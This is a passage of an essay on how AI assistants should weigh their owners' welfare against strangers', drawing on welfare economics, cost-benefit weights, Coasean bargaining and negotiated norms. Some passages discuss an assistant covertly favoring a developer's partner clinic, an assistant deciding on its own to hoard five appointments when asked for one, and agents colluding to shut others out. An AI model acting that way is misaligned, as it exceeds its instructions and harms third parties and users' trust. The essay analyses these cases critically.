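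Suppose the clinic chain's patients have a weight of 1.2 and everybody else has a weight of 1. When Ana competes with one of them for a slot, the extra weight changes the result only if her need is greater than theirs by less than a fifth. If that happens in one contest out of 20, and she has three such contests a year, the chance that she loses an appointment to favoritism in a given year is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 percent. Even then, it would look like any other lost appointment. An auditor with records of 10,000 such contests would have about 500 altered results, which should be enough to reveal a pattern if the auditor can measure need.

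An auditor can test the assistant without knowing the correct weights. The auditor gives it two patients who want the same slot, notes its choice, then swaps their names and clinics but not their medical facts. An assistant that counts everyone equally should choose the patient with the worse mole both times. If it chooses the chain's patient both times, something other than need is affecting its choice. Researchers have long tested employers in a similar way, by sending out matching job applications under different names.

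The swap won't catch favoritism built into the definition of need. The chain got its advantage by convincing the developer that keeping the same doctor matters medically. If the auditor treats continuity of care as a medical fact and leaves it in place, the assistant will pass. People would then have to debate how much continuity should count, and the chain would send experts to the hearing. The tests would also have to cover the tasks people use assistants for, since a model's exchange rates between people can more than double from one task to another.

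Ana can only partly check her assistant herself. She is more likely to notice bad service than to notice that the assistant left out a good option. She can't easily judge a dermatologist's skill, and she will be able to check less as assistants take on work she doesn't understand. If her assistant harms strangers in a way that profits its developer and doesn't hurt her, she has little reason to check.

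A shared set of weights is also a more attractive target for lobbyists, because a single change affects everybody. If millions of people had their own weights, a lobbyist would have to persuade them separately. Separate ownership offers less protection if most owners never change the default setting, because the lobbyist can then reach them by persuading the developer.

The risk of capture is therefore a somewhat stronger objection to impartial assistants, mainly because "everyone's welfare" can be used to excuse almost any single decision. It is a much weaker objection to an assistant that follows a narrow rule, such as a limit on held appointments, for the sake of strangers. Outsiders may find it easier to check whether an assistant followed such a rule than whether a loyal assistant got its owner the best deal.

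### How far the safeguards help

Publishing an assistant's rules lets outsiders compare its conduct with them. Because xAI had started publishing Grok's instructions in May 2025, people could read the line about politically incorrect claims in July and argue about its part in that month's episode, though publication hadn't prevented it. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) states that Claude is central to the company's commercial success, so readers know to look for places where the rules suit the business. But the document covers Anthropic's mainline production models, not necessarily every model it uses internally, and the company expects to revise it. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* suggests that Anthropic commit to consulting Amanda Askell, its philosopher who works on Claude's character, and the latest Claude Opus model about any change, and to announcing publicly when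 it overrides either of them. That could expose pressure from the company's leadership, though neither is independent of Anthropic, since Askell works there and Claude is its product.

Outside auditors have to check whether a model follows its published rules, and paying them creates another opening for capture. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* describes a July 2026 proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for an industry-funded standards body, overseen by the federal government, that would test models before release. Stigler would have expected this body to drift toward favoring the companies that funded it. He thought it pointless to preach to regulators about the public interest, and wanted to change their political support and reward them for something other than serving the industry. For AI auditors, this might mean that a public body assigns them and pays them from a fixed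 levy, and that patients' groups can see the results. The public body would need some independence too, given how governments have behaved in these cases.

Audits can also reduce competition. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) reports the economist Sam Peltzman's point that rules with real benefits may still favor large firms. Big drug companies can afford safety trials more easily than small ones, and many smaller American banks closed or merged because of the cost of reforms after the 2008 financial crisis. If only three developers could afford an audit, lobbying would be easier because there would be fewer companies to persuade.

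Competition between developers helps owners more than strangers, because only owners can leave a bad assistant. It also limits a developer's power over its customers, since a buyer who dislikes one company's restrictions can switch to another. The Pentagon, for example, had other suppliers willing to accept its terms.

Some companies favor open weights, which let anybody download, modify and run a trained model. (Weights here are the numbers inside the model, not welfare weights.) Outsiders can then test the model without the company's permission, and the company can't quietly change a copy that somebody else is running. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Zuckerberg argue that openness keeps a few gatekeepers from controlling AI. Amodei worries more that dangerous abilities will spread faster than anyone can contain them, and Axios notes that nobody can monitor or recall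 an open model once it is released. Each executive's position suits his business fairly well, as Stigler would have predicted, but that doesn't make any of the positions wrong.

Open weights offer some protection from governments, which the other safeguards mostly don't, since auditors and rival companies in one country all work under the same law. Someone who downloaded a model from abroad could avoid her own government's rules about what it may say, but she would get whatever its foreign developer, or that developer's government, had trained into it. Ana also couldn't tell from open weights how much her assistant cares about strangers, because that depends on billions of unlabeled numbers.

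## Why favoring the owner is also a value judgment

Suppose nobody sets welfare weights, and every assistant buys whatever its owner most wants and can afford. Some people still end up with more than others. Under certain conditions, an economist can work out which weights would have led a planner to choose the same outcome, and those weights favor people with money.

### The weights in a market

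An equilibrium in a competitive economy is a set of prices at which people want to buy exactly what is for sale. In *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, Negishi (1960) gave a new proof that an equilibrium exists and showed that it maximizes a weighted sum of everyone's utilities. Each person's weight is the inverse of their marginal utility of money, which is the welfare they get from one more dollar.

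To see why, suppose an extra dollar adds m to Ana's welfare. She keeps buying coffee until the last cup adds only as much welfare as spending its price on something else would. If a cup costs p dollars, her last one therefore adds m × p. Weighting her welfare by 1/m gives that cup a weighted value of p. Ben pays the same price, so if we weight his welfare by 1 over his own m, his last cup also has a weighted value of p, however rich he is. Moving a cup from one of them to the other therefore can't raise the weighted total. Negishi assumed that each extra unit adds no more welfare than the one before, which rules out gains from larger rearrangements too.

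If welfare is the logarithm of income, an extra dollar adds 1/20,000 to the welfare of someone who earns $20,000 a year and 1/200,000 to that of someone who earns $200,000. The market's weights are proportional to the inverses of these fractions, so it gives the richer person's welfare ten times the weight of the poorer person's.

Suppose Ana earns $20,000, Ben earns $200,000, and their assistants bid for the same appointment. On the logarithmic scale, the appointment would raise Ana's welfare by 0.002 and Ben's by 0.0005, so Ana's assistant will bid up to about $40 and Ben's up to about $100. Ben gets the appointment, although it would do Ana four times as much good.

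That comparison assumes that Ana's and Ben's welfare can be measured on the same scale, which Robbins thought no evidence could show. Someone who agrees with him can deny that the market favors Ben, but without a common scale, they also can't claim that it counts Ana and Ben equally.

Argenziano and Gilboa (2016), in *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market*, measure welfare in just-noticeable steps, a common scale in psychology. People tend to notice a change only if it is large enough in proportion to what they already have, so an extra dollar a day matters to somebody who lives on one dollar but not to somebody who spends $500. Welfare measured this way is logarithmic. If everyone is equally sensitive to some good, such as savings, the weight the market gives each person's welfare is then proportional to how much of that good they have. Argenziano and Gilboa call this "one dollar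 one vote". They prefer to count everyone's just-noticeable steps equally, which they call "one person one vote", but that is also a moral choice.

They don't blame the market for the inequality. If money were the only good, people would have nothing to trade, and everyone would keep what they started with. That outcome would also maximize a weighted sum, with the largest weights for the richest people. Negishi used the weights as a mathematical tool and didn't claim they were fair.

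### From shoppers to assistants

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) connect this result to AI in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, describing a perfect market as a form of alignment because it brings separate decisions into line with a single social welfare function. People who start with little have a low weight in that function. The paper also cites the second welfare theorem, which holds that a perfect market could produce the best outcome under any set of weights if society first redistributed what people own. So anyone who relies on markets to combine everyone's interests has to choose a starting distribution or accept the existing one.

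An assistant that shops for its owner acts much like a consumer in Negishi's model. Money can also buy a better assistant. If Ben pays for one that checks every clinic once a second, and Ana's free one checks every ten minutes, Ben has an advantage even when appointments cost nothing.

The comparison with a market is imperfect. If everyone had an equally good assistant for free, Ben would lose his advantage in speed, though he could still outbid Ana for anything with a price. Free assistants may also serve somebody besides their owners. Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues point out in *AI loyalty* (2020) that companies often charge users nothing and make money from their data and attention instead.

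Generous owners direct some of their assistants' help to other people. If Ben gives a tenth of his income to a charity for malaria nets, his assistant will help children who have never heard of him. But the strangers Ben cares about will gain more than the strangers Ana cares about, because he has ten times as much to give. The law also limits what owners can buy. Ben can't legally buy a donor heart or a second vote, so a law-abiding assistant can't buy them for him.

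Harms without a price make the result worse than "one dollar one vote". Negishi's model has no such harms, because each person's utility depends only on what that person consumes. In the clinic example, hoarding appointments gives one owner 3 units of welfare and takes 8 from other people. If everybody's assistant hoards and the harm falls evenly, each person gains 3 and loses 8. Everyone ends up 5 units worse off, so the outcome can't maximize any weighted sum of welfare with positive weights, even one that favors the rich.

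Negishi also assumed that everyone starts with something to sell. On the logarithmic scale, a person's weight shrinks towards zero as their income does. Children with no money count only to the extent that adults spend money on them. Animals and people who aren't born yet can't buy anything, so they depend entirely on the concern of living owners. Adults without an assistant can still spend their own money, but anyone who has an assistant will beat them to free appointments.

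### How governments count a dollar

Governments face a similar choice when they compare the benefits of a proposed rule with its costs. In cost-benefit analysis, officials estimate how much people would pay to get the benefits or avoid the losses, and add up the amounts. Economists often call the result an unweighted total. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) rejected that label in *Circular A-4* (2023), its guidance to federal agencies. OMB explained that every total uses weights, and that the traditional weights treat a dollar as equally valuable to everyone, whatever their income.

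OMB allowed agencies to use another set of weights:

weight = (group's median income ÷ national median income)^−1.4

The 1.4 is an elasticity, meaning that when someone's income rises by 1 percent, the value to them of an extra dollar falls by about 1.4 percent. A group with half the national median income gets a weight of about 2.6, and a group with twice the median gets about 0.38. An elasticity of 0 counts everyone's dollars equally. An elasticity of 1 corresponds to logarithmic welfare and exactly cancels the extra weight that the rich get in a market.

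Suppose a safety rule would be worth $40 million to households earning half the median income and would impose $100 million in costs on households earning twice the median.

| Elasticity | Weight at half the median | Weight at twice the median | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (traditional) | 1 | 1 | −$60 million |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | +$30 million |
| 1.3 (current UK figure) | 2.46 | 0.41 | +$58 million |
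| 1.4 (US figure in 2023) | 2.64 | 0.38 | +$68 million |

The rule passes at any elasticity above about 0.66, so an official could approve it without knowing the exact figure. She would only need to believe that a dollar is worth at least two and a half times as much to the poorer households as to the richer ones, which have four times the income.

Agencies didn't have to use the income weights, and any agency that did also had to publish the traditional total. OMB made an exception for the risk of death. Richer people will usually pay more to avoid a small risk of dying, but OMB told agencies to value everyone's safety at the same rate and not to apply income weights to it. American agencies already valued lives this way under the traditional method, so even then officials didn't let willingness to pay decide whose life mattered more.

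Many specialists opposed the income weights. An expert who reviewed OMB's draft wrote in *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* that most reviewers considered its approach to distribution ill-advised. Critics also said the weights could justify waste. With a weight of 2.6, spending $25,000 of middle-income taxpayers' money to save a poor family's $10,000 roof counts as a gain, but giving the family $15,000 in cash would be cheaper and leave them better off. Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) defends income weights as a way to assess rules without a bias against people with low incomes.

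On January 31, 2025, President Trump ordered OMB to revoke the circular and reinstate its 2003 version (White House, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, 2025). Under that version, agencies count dollars equally in their main total and describe separately who gains and who loses. OMB's guidance on federal spending, Circular A-94, contained the same income weights, and Robinson (2025) noted in *Guidance Is Not Enough* that OMB had not rescinded that circular.

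The traditional total is least informative about rules that only move money. If a rule takes $100 from one person and gives it to another, the total is zero no matter who gains. In November, Speck (2026) reported in *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates* that Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center want the White House to stop requiring cost-benefit analysis for tax and transfer rules.

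British officials may still use income weights. *The Green Book 2026*, the Treasury's guide to assessing public spending, contains the same formula with an elasticity of 1.3, and officials who apply it must show the weighted and unweighted results together. The Treasury chose 1.3 after reviewing international evidence. But it uses 1.0 for the same quantity in *Green Book supplementary guidance: discounting*, which explains how to compare present and future benefits. At 1.0, a household with half the median income would have a weight of 2 instead of about 2.5.

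British officials also have to decide who counts. They normally include only UK residents, and for most projects they look no more than 60 years ahead. The designer of an impartial assistant would have to make similar decisions about foreigners and future people.

### Outcomes that nobody chose

Defenders of owner-weighted assistants can reply that Negishi's weights are only a mathematical description, and that nobody decided Ben's welfare should count ten times as much as Ana's. Hayek made the general version of this argument in the second volume of *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1976). He thought that only people's conduct and the rules governing it could be just or unjust. Market incomes result from countless separate decisions, and nobody intends the overall pattern, so he considered it meaningless to call that pattern unjust. He admitted that many market outcomes would be very unjust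 if somebody had allocated them deliberately.

The American lawyer and economist Robert Hale had challenged this view of markets half a century earlier in *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923). A hungry man can't eat the food in a shop without paying, because the law protects the shopkeeper's property. To earn money he usually has to work for somebody else, because the law also protects the factory owner's machines. The factory owner needs workers, who are legally free to refuse. Each side's income therefore depends partly on how much pressure the law allows it to put on the other. Hale didn't think such coercion was always wrong, but he showed that a government can't enforce property rights without affecting who gets what, and that enforcing different rights would produce different incomes.

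The philosophers Liam Murphy and Thomas Nagel applied similar reasoning to taxes in *The Myth of Ownership* (2002). They argued that pretax income can't be a neutral starting point for deciding whether a tax is fair, because most of that income wouldn't exist without a government. There would be no courts to enforce contracts and few secure property rights. People tend to think of their pretax income as naturally theirs and of taxes as something the government takes from them, but Murphy and Nagel concluded that people have to judge the whole system of property and taxes together.

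Appointments depend on legal choices too. A city could make a booking lapse unless the patient confirms it within an hour. Ana's assistant could then hold five slots only briefly, even if nobody changed its weights.

Hayek could accept much of this. He agreed that people can improve laws, and he wanted them to choose general rules without aiming at a particular income for anybody. A designer who builds assistants that put owners first is choosing a general rule, and she doesn't know which individuals will gain from it. But she wouldn't know that either if her assistants counted everyone equally. And she can foresee that people with more money and better software will usually do better under the owner-first rule.

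Hayek's point about deliberate allocation also applies here, because engineers design assistants, whereas nobody designs the price of tin. If engineers train an assistant to ignore strangers, they have made a decision about strangers, even if they can't predict which ones will lose an appointment.

Ben may still have a right to his income, because human conventions can create real entitlements, as the rules of a lottery do for the winner. But Hale, Murphy and Nagel's arguments mean that people who defend a system of property have to give reasons for it, and can't treat the incomes it produces as facts of nature.

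### Leaving redistribution to taxes

In *Why the Legal System Is Less Efficient than the Income Tax in Redistributing Income* (1994), the economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell offered another defense of counting dollars equally. They argued that a society that wants to help the poor should do it through taxes and benefits, and make its other legal rules as efficient as possible.

Suppose each late cancellation does $40 of harm to other patients. An efficient clinic would charge everyone $40 for canceling late. It could try to help the poor by charging them $10 and the rich $200, but fees that rise with income would discourage work, just as a tax does. They would also lead poor patients to cancel too readily and rich ones to turn up for appointments they no longer needed. With a $40 fee for everyone and slightly higher taxes on the rich, society could help the poor just as much without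 distorting how people use the clinic.

This is a good argument against an assistant that uses every booking to redistribute income, but it doesn't support one that ignores strangers. By Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning, Ana must pay the $40 because her cancellation harms other people. An assistant that holds five slots because nobody charges for them is inefficient by their standard. Income taxes also can't address needs unrelated to income. If Ana and the next patient earn the same amount, no income tax will ensure that the one with the more dangerous mole sees a doctor first.

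The argument also compares two ways of giving the poor the same amount of help. If the legislature never passes the tax, the choice is between inefficient help and no help. Suppose different fees would cost the rich $130,000 for every $100,000 that reached the poor, while a tax would cost them $115,000. The tax is better, but if the rich have ten times the income of the poor and welfare is logarithmic in income, the fees are still far better than nothing.

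Climate economists have faced this problem because no government can tax the whole world. Models that maximize global welfare with equal weights would recommend equalizing incomes across regions. Stanton (2010), in *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models*, explains that modelers prevent this by using Negishi weights, which freeze the current distribution of income between regions. She adds that most users of the models don't know about these weights. According to Argenziano and Gilboa, the practical reason for Negishi weights is that equal weights would call for immediate transfers from rich regions to poor ones, whatever the effects on the climate.

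Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on Stanton's article, objects that a good policy gives equal weight to its effects on each person's welfare, even if worldwide redistribution is impossible. A modeler could rule out cash transfers and still count a $100 flood loss as far worse for a farmer living on $2,000 a year than for a banker earning $200,000.

Assistants will also compete across borders, where people share no tax system. But even within one country, a company isn't entitled to redistribute income through its assistants just because taxes don't. The legislature may have considered higher taxes and rejected them, in which case the company would be overruling it. Still, a person who says taxes should deal with inequality and then opposes those taxes is accepting the market's weights.

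### Loyalty to a client

People expect lawyers, doctors and financial advisers to put their clients first, and few regard this as a sinister judgment about whose welfare counts. Aguirre and colleagues want AI assistants to meet a similar standard. They call an assistant loyal if its designers minimize conflicts of interest, tell users about any that remain, and prioritize users' interests.

Their argument is mostly about conflicts between users and companies, such as an assistant that steers its owner to products its developer profits from. An assistant can be loyal to its owner over its developer and still care about strangers. Ana's assistant could refuse to favor a clinic that paid its developer and still leave four appointments for other patients.

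Aguirre and colleagues also answer Russell's example of the robot that delays a plane for its owner. They argue that a truly loyal assistant would reflect its owner's values and social etiquette, so it would consider other people because its owner does. They suggest letting owners choose how much weight to give others, above a required minimum. In the clinic example, a minimum of 0.4 for each stranger, just above the threshold of three-eighths, would stop Ana's assistant from hoarding. That minimum is a welfare weight, and someone other than Ana must set it. Aguirre and colleagues concede that letting assistants learn their owners' values would not stop bad people from using them to do harm.

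The comparison with lawyers only partly supports owner-weighted assistants. Most people think a defense lawyer should work hard even for a client she believes is guilty. The usual justification is that the prosecution also has a lawyer, a judge hears both sides, and courts punish lawyers who lie to them or destroy evidence. Under those conditions, loyal lawyers may produce fairer verdicts than lawyers who each try to act as the judge. This justification takes everyone's interests into account, including the victim's, much like Goodin's argument for having each lifeguard watch one part of a beach. But when Ana's assistant takes five appointments, nobody represents the other patients or hears their side.

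Human agents also understand duties that nobody has written down. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room, and somebody later puts a vase in its path. If its designers reward it only for moving boxes, it will knock the vase over. A person hired to move the boxes would walk around the vase even if her contract didn't mention it, because she might have to pay for the damage or lose future work, and would probably feel guilty. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that AI systems will also have to draw on norms from outside their stated rewards. A secretary devoted to her employer may still hold a door for a stranger, but an assistant that gives strangers a weight of 0 has no reason to.

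Loyalty may also matter for its own sake. Ana tells her assistant private things because she trusts it to act for her, and some people would say her trust creates a duty to her, even if breaking that duty would do slightly more good. That could justify giving owners some extra weight. It wouldn't justify giving everyone else a weight of 0, which even a defense lawyer's duties don't allow.

### When both choices involve values

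An impartial assistant and an owner-weighted one both rely on a judgment about whose welfare counts, but one judgment can be better than the other. Critics of impartial assistants are right that putting the owner first is often simpler. When Ana's assistant chooses a film for her to watch alone, nobody else's welfare is at stake, so it has no reason to compare her with anyone. Giving strangers a weight of 0 also requires no information about them and leaves lobbyists with no table of weights to change.

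But a weight that is easy to apply can still be wrong. An engineer who doesn't know whether a machine weighs two tons or three shouldn't design the floor as if it weighed nothing. Similarly, a designer who doesn't know whether a stranger should count as much as Ana or half as much may still have good reason to reject a weight of 0.

Both kinds of assistant raise the question of who has the right to choose. The patients behind Ana never agreed to have their interests ignored. The company could say that it only sells a tool, and that nobody blames telephone makers when a caller books too many appointments. That defense is reasonable if Ana tells her assistant to book five slots, but much weaker if she asks for one convenient appointment and the assistant decides to hold five, because then the company's design has determined what happens to the other patients.

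The two assistants' mistakes also harm different people. An impartial assistant that overestimates a stranger's need may take away something Ana was relying on. An assistant that ignores strangers may make each of them wait only a few extra days, but it can do this every time it makes a booking.

Owners may have more freedom with an owner-weighted assistant if its maker lets them adjust how much weight it gives to others. The other patients can't adjust either an owner-weighted assistant or an impartial one.

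## Personal agents bound by shared rules

Most critics of impartial assistants would give everybody a *personal agent*, an AI system that acts and negotiates for one person. Few want an assistant that would do anything for its owner, and most would rely on rivalry, bargaining or agreed rules to protect other people. They hope that nobody will then have to add up the welfare of Ana and the patients waiting behind her.

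### Agents that check one another

Zuckerberg relies mostly on rivalry between agents. In Meta's August essay, he imagines that only one person has a superintelligent lawyer, which gives that person an unfair advantage in court even when they are wrong. He argues that if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are now, when one side can often afford better help. He makes the same argument about cybersecurity and business. Since no single system can be benevolent to everyone, he wants people to have agents that share their goals and that compete with and check other people's agents. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) quotes him saying that putting the technology "in everybody's hands" is one way to achieve individual empowerment and checks and balances.

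The lawyer example depends on the court. Two equally good lawyers may help a judge see which side the law favors, but legislators and earlier judges have already decided whose interests the law protects when, for example, an owner wants to sell a flat and the tenant wants to stay. The clinics have no judge and no rule against holding five slots, so equally capable agents would race to book the slots.

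Rivalry also depends on the rivals being roughly equal. Zuckerberg promises free agents for billions of people and an auction for anyone who wants to pay for extra computing power. He says the auction will keep prices as low as possible and direct capacity to whatever people collectively find most valuable. But richer people can bid more. If Ben bids $5 for computing time to retouch his vacation photos and Ana bids $2 to dispute a hospital bill, the photos come first. Ben can also buy his agent more computing time before it bargains with hers.

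One experiment suggests that a weaker agent might get Ana worse deals. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let Claude models trade their belongings, with no human involvement once bargaining began. In two of four parallel markets, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model, or the much smaller Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, while the median price was $12. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference. People rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair, so those with the weaker model didn't seem to notice their disadvantage, which would make it hard to correct. However, the participants were volunteers from one company, and extra computing power might matter less than the gap between these two models.

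Zuckerberg also accepts "important legal and safety boundaries" on what agents do for their owners. Meta is giving its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and to review each release against them. Some of those criteria will have to balance one owner's wish to learn chemistry against the safety of people another owner might poison. The directors may do this well, but they will be making a central judgment for billions of people about whose interests count, and how much.

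### A price on diesel fumes

Bargaining plays a larger part in Seb Krier's essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity. He starts from the economist Ronald Coase's argument that a polluter and a neighbor could reach a deal without regulation if bargaining were cheap and easy. People rarely make such deals because finding one another, haggling and enforcing the result cost too much. Krier expects personal agents to cut these costs from thousands of dollars to pennies.

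His main example is a delivery truck whose route passes a house where a child has asthma. With invented prices, the family's agent might announce a fee of $9 for driving a diesel truck down the street. The truck's agent calculates that a detour would cost $6 in time and fuel, so it sends the truck around. If the fee were $2, the agent would pay it and the truck would take the street. The city doesn't have to ban diesel or estimate how much fumes bother each household.

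The fee depends on the family starting with a right to clean air. If the driver starts with a right to use the street, the family has to offer at least $6 to keep the truck away, and they may be able to afford only $4. The truck then drives past the same child, although bargaining is just as easy. Krier concedes that wealth affects bids, and that people often demand more to give up a right than they would pay to get it. He calls the allocation of starting rights a "normative, collective choice". He would begin with the rights that courts have developed over centuries and leave changes to democratic politics. Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* that voluntary trade presupposes property, contract and agency law. Somebody has to weigh the child's health against the driver's time before the agents can bargain.

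Krier offers several remedies for unequal wealth. Governments or charities could pay for basic agents, as governments pay for public defenders, or hand out vouchers modeled on Sweden's school vouchers. Everyone could also get a basic allowance of computing power. On questions such as a neighborhood's character, agents would vote instead of bidding, with one vote per person. The law would limit what any agent may do, the company providing the agent would add its own terms, and the user would direct it within those limits. The state would also ban risks that nobody should be able to buy, such as engineered pandemics.

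These remedies also require decisions about whose interests count. Krier notes that a central list of services deserving vouchers would recreate the planner he wants to avoid. An equal vote gives a resident who slightly dislikes trucks as much influence as one whose child can't breathe near them. The result may also depend on whether the street, the district or the whole city votes, and somebody has to decide that beforehand.

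Bargaining can fail even when it takes no time or money. Hadfield and Koh note that owners often gain from having a negotiator who isn't desperate for a deal, and that they can shape an AI agent's preferences quite freely. If two neighbors could share a gain of $10 by agreeing on hours for a leaf blower, but each has told their agent to accept no less than $7 of it, they will reach no deal and gain nothing. Hadfield and Koh warn that shaping agents this way could become a race to the bottom.

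Bargaining in groups adds the problem of holdouts, who withhold consent to get a higher payment. When a developer needs every homeowner's consent, Krier would have each of them privately state the lowest payment they would accept, and pay them all a common price. He says that nobody could then raise their own payment by exaggerating, but the person whose figure sets the price may be able to. If three homeowners would accept $10,000, $20,000 and $30,000, the lowest common price that satisfies all of them is $30,000. The third could get $35,000 by claiming to need it, provided the developer will pay $105,000 in total. Krier would also charge habitual high bidders a fee based on the price they claim, but some of them, such as the parents of a sick child, might honestly bid high every day.

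*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models a harm that personal agents could only partly reduce by bargaining. A firm that replaces workers with AI reduces demand for other firms' products as well as its own. If every worker had an agent that bargained with her employer, firms would automate less, but still too much, because each employer would ignore the sales that other firms lose. The firms could bargain with one another, but in the model they can't sustain a coalition of all firms. Coase himself acknowledged that private bargaining breaks down when it involves large numbers of parties.

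### Negotiated norms

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes that an assistant mainly serve its user while following norms that everyone with a stake has negotiated, much as self-driving cars should follow the rules of the road. This is a form of contractualism, a family of views in which principles get their force from fair agreement. The norms would stop assistants from imposing "unreasonable externalities" on other people.

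The paper's case for personal agents bound by shared rules is largely practical. Self-interested people can accept norms that benefit all of them, so the arrangement doesn't depend on an unrealistically benevolent developer. People can debate a few standards without negotiating every detail of how a system works, and an assistant has to learn only those standards, not everybody's preferences. If people haven't reached an agreement, the assistant could follow the norms they would probably agree to. According to the paper, there is no great loss in letting each assistant serve its own user where assistants barely affect outsiders.

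Some norms would protect people even against a majority. The paper suggests that copyright holders might have a veto over an AI system that copies their stories, even if most users would enjoy the copies. It argues that mutual respect requires taking claims of ownership seriously. But somebody still has to decide that a writer's claim, unlike a reader's enjoyment, is strong enough to justify a veto.

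Three later papers develop the idea. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) treats fair agreement as an ideal that AI systems can approximate with less demanding methods when resources are limited. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes binding agents with enforceable contracts, so that good conduct wouldn't depend on their benevolence. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) studies agents that write their own contracts, and holds that agents acting for people should cooperate only when both sides benefit. A contract that benefits both sides may still do nothing for anyone else. For example, two patients' agents could agree to pass canceled appointments only to each other.

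### Holding five places in line

Ana's five appointments break no law, so Zuckerberg's legal boundaries don't stop her agent from holding them. Hanson suggests another possible check in *Russell's Human Compatible*, which is that other people's robots would police a loyal one. For example, the other patients' agents might stop telling Ana's agent about free slots.

Hoarding was worth 3 units of welfare to Ana. If the other agents' tips are worth 10 to her, the threat of losing them will deter her agent only when it expects more than a 30 percent chance of being caught. To catch it, the other agents would need to know who holds each slot, information that clinics normally keep private. They would also need a reliable way to tell agents apart, and Hadfield and Koh wrote in 2025 that AI agents had no system of identity and registration. The threat would not deter the agent of an owner who needs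 nothing from the other agents.

The agents would also need a standard for what counts as a violation. A father booking for three children may need three slots, and whoever decides whether that is a violation must weigh his convenience against strangers' delays. Agents that can coordinate against hoarders might also coordinate for worse purposes. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which independent pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level, along with evidence from German gas stations. Patients' agents might similarly save slots for one another and shut out people who book by telephone.

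Krier's bargaining system could make hoarding more profitable. If a booking gives Ana a right she can sell, and her agent grabs five slots in a second, she has four to sell. If the clinic keeps that right and gives unused slots to the next patient, she gains nothing from the extra four. The system could work with either rule, but somebody has to choose one. A negotiated limit of one slot per patient would stop the hoarding directly, though people would still have to decide what to do about the father.

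### A household that sells its clean air

Truck operators who pay a separate fee for each street will look for the lowest one. Krier's own example is a poor farmer who sells pollution rights cheaply to a rich factory because he needs the cash. In the same way, parents who are behind on the rent may accept $2 a truck, even if their child, who will breathe the fumes, has worse asthma than the child of parents who hold out for $9.

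A voucher for a better agent might get these parents $5 instead of $2, but they would still need the money. An equal vote would protect the child only if enough neighbors voted against the trucks. Krier also suggests that the agents of 10,000 residents could form a coalition and demand a high price from a polluter. That would raise the residents' income, but if they need money badly enough, they may still accept the pollution in exchange for it.

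*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests giving each user's agent the same amount of a special currency to bid for shared resources. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who wanted an auction to pass an "envy test", meaning that nobody should prefer another person's purchases and leftover money to their own. If trucks and residents bid for the use of streets in this currency, a rich family couldn't outbid a poor one simply by being rich. But a family with a sick child would have to spend currency on clean air that a healthy family could spend on something else.

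The parents might also want to sell their special currency for cash. Tomašev and colleagues recognize that regulators would have to control such exchanges. Either a ban on the sale or a negotiated cap on fumes would protect the child's air by overruling the parents, who could reasonably object that they had meant to spend the money on inhalers. Whoever sets the cap has to compare the child's health with the family's need for income.

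### People with no agent

Zuckerberg and Krier both want agents to be available to people who can't afford them. Brendan Luyt, who teaches information studies in Singapore, questions how easily a company can do this. In the Lowy Institute's *No, Mark Zuckerberg, the future is not (yet) for everyone*, he recalls that Zuckerberg defended subsidized Facebook access for developing countries in 2015, and argues that Facebook benefited most. UN investigators later documented the platform's role in spreading hate speech in Myanmar. The Next Web's *Mark Zuckerberg’s ‘personal superintelligence’ pitch lands as a Rorschach test* reports a related worry, that an agent involved in people's health, finances and relationships could collect their data and make them dependent on Meta. So having an agent may not be enough to protect a person's interests.

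Some people will refuse an agent, and babies can't instruct one. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their auction assumes everyone takes part, and that people who can't or don't want to would probably need other mechanisms. A public body could appoint an agent to bid on behalf of people who aren't born yet, against a factory that would pollute their groundwater, but the public body would have to choose the agent's budget. With $1 million the agent might lose to the factory, and with $1 billion it might win, so choosing the budget would be much like choosing a welfare weight.

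Norms can protect absent people without a budget, as a law against poisoning wells protects travelers who haven't arrived yet. *Beyond Preferences* argues that all relevant stakeholders should negotiate the norms, but somebody has to decide who is relevant and who speaks for the unborn. The negotiators will find it easy to agree on a rule that burdens somebody else.

### An emergency

Krier describes a woman in labor who needs the fastest route to the hospital. Her neighbors' agents drop their road fees to zero, or pay her to come through, because their owners want her to arrive quickly. But one household that doesn't care could demand $500 when she has no time to find another route. Krier also writes that "verified emergencies" would pass for free. If this is a rule that binds every household, somebody has to decide how much proof to demand and what qualifies, which might not include a man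 racing to see his dying father.

Under Zuckerberg's arrangement, a loyal agent would give way if its owner wanted it to or if the law required it, as traffic laws already require drivers to make room for ambulances. A negotiated norm also works well here, since almost anyone would accept a minute's delay to let a stranger reach the hospital, partly because they might need the same help one day. As with the mask that prevents a severe illness, nearly any reasonable weights give the same answer.

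The clinics are harder because a mole may or may not be dangerous. People could easily agree that urgent patients should go first and still disagree about whether a 1 percent chance of cancer is enough to count as urgent, or whether it takes a 10 percent chance. To decide, they have to compare one patient's risk with another's delay.

### How much agreement a limit needs

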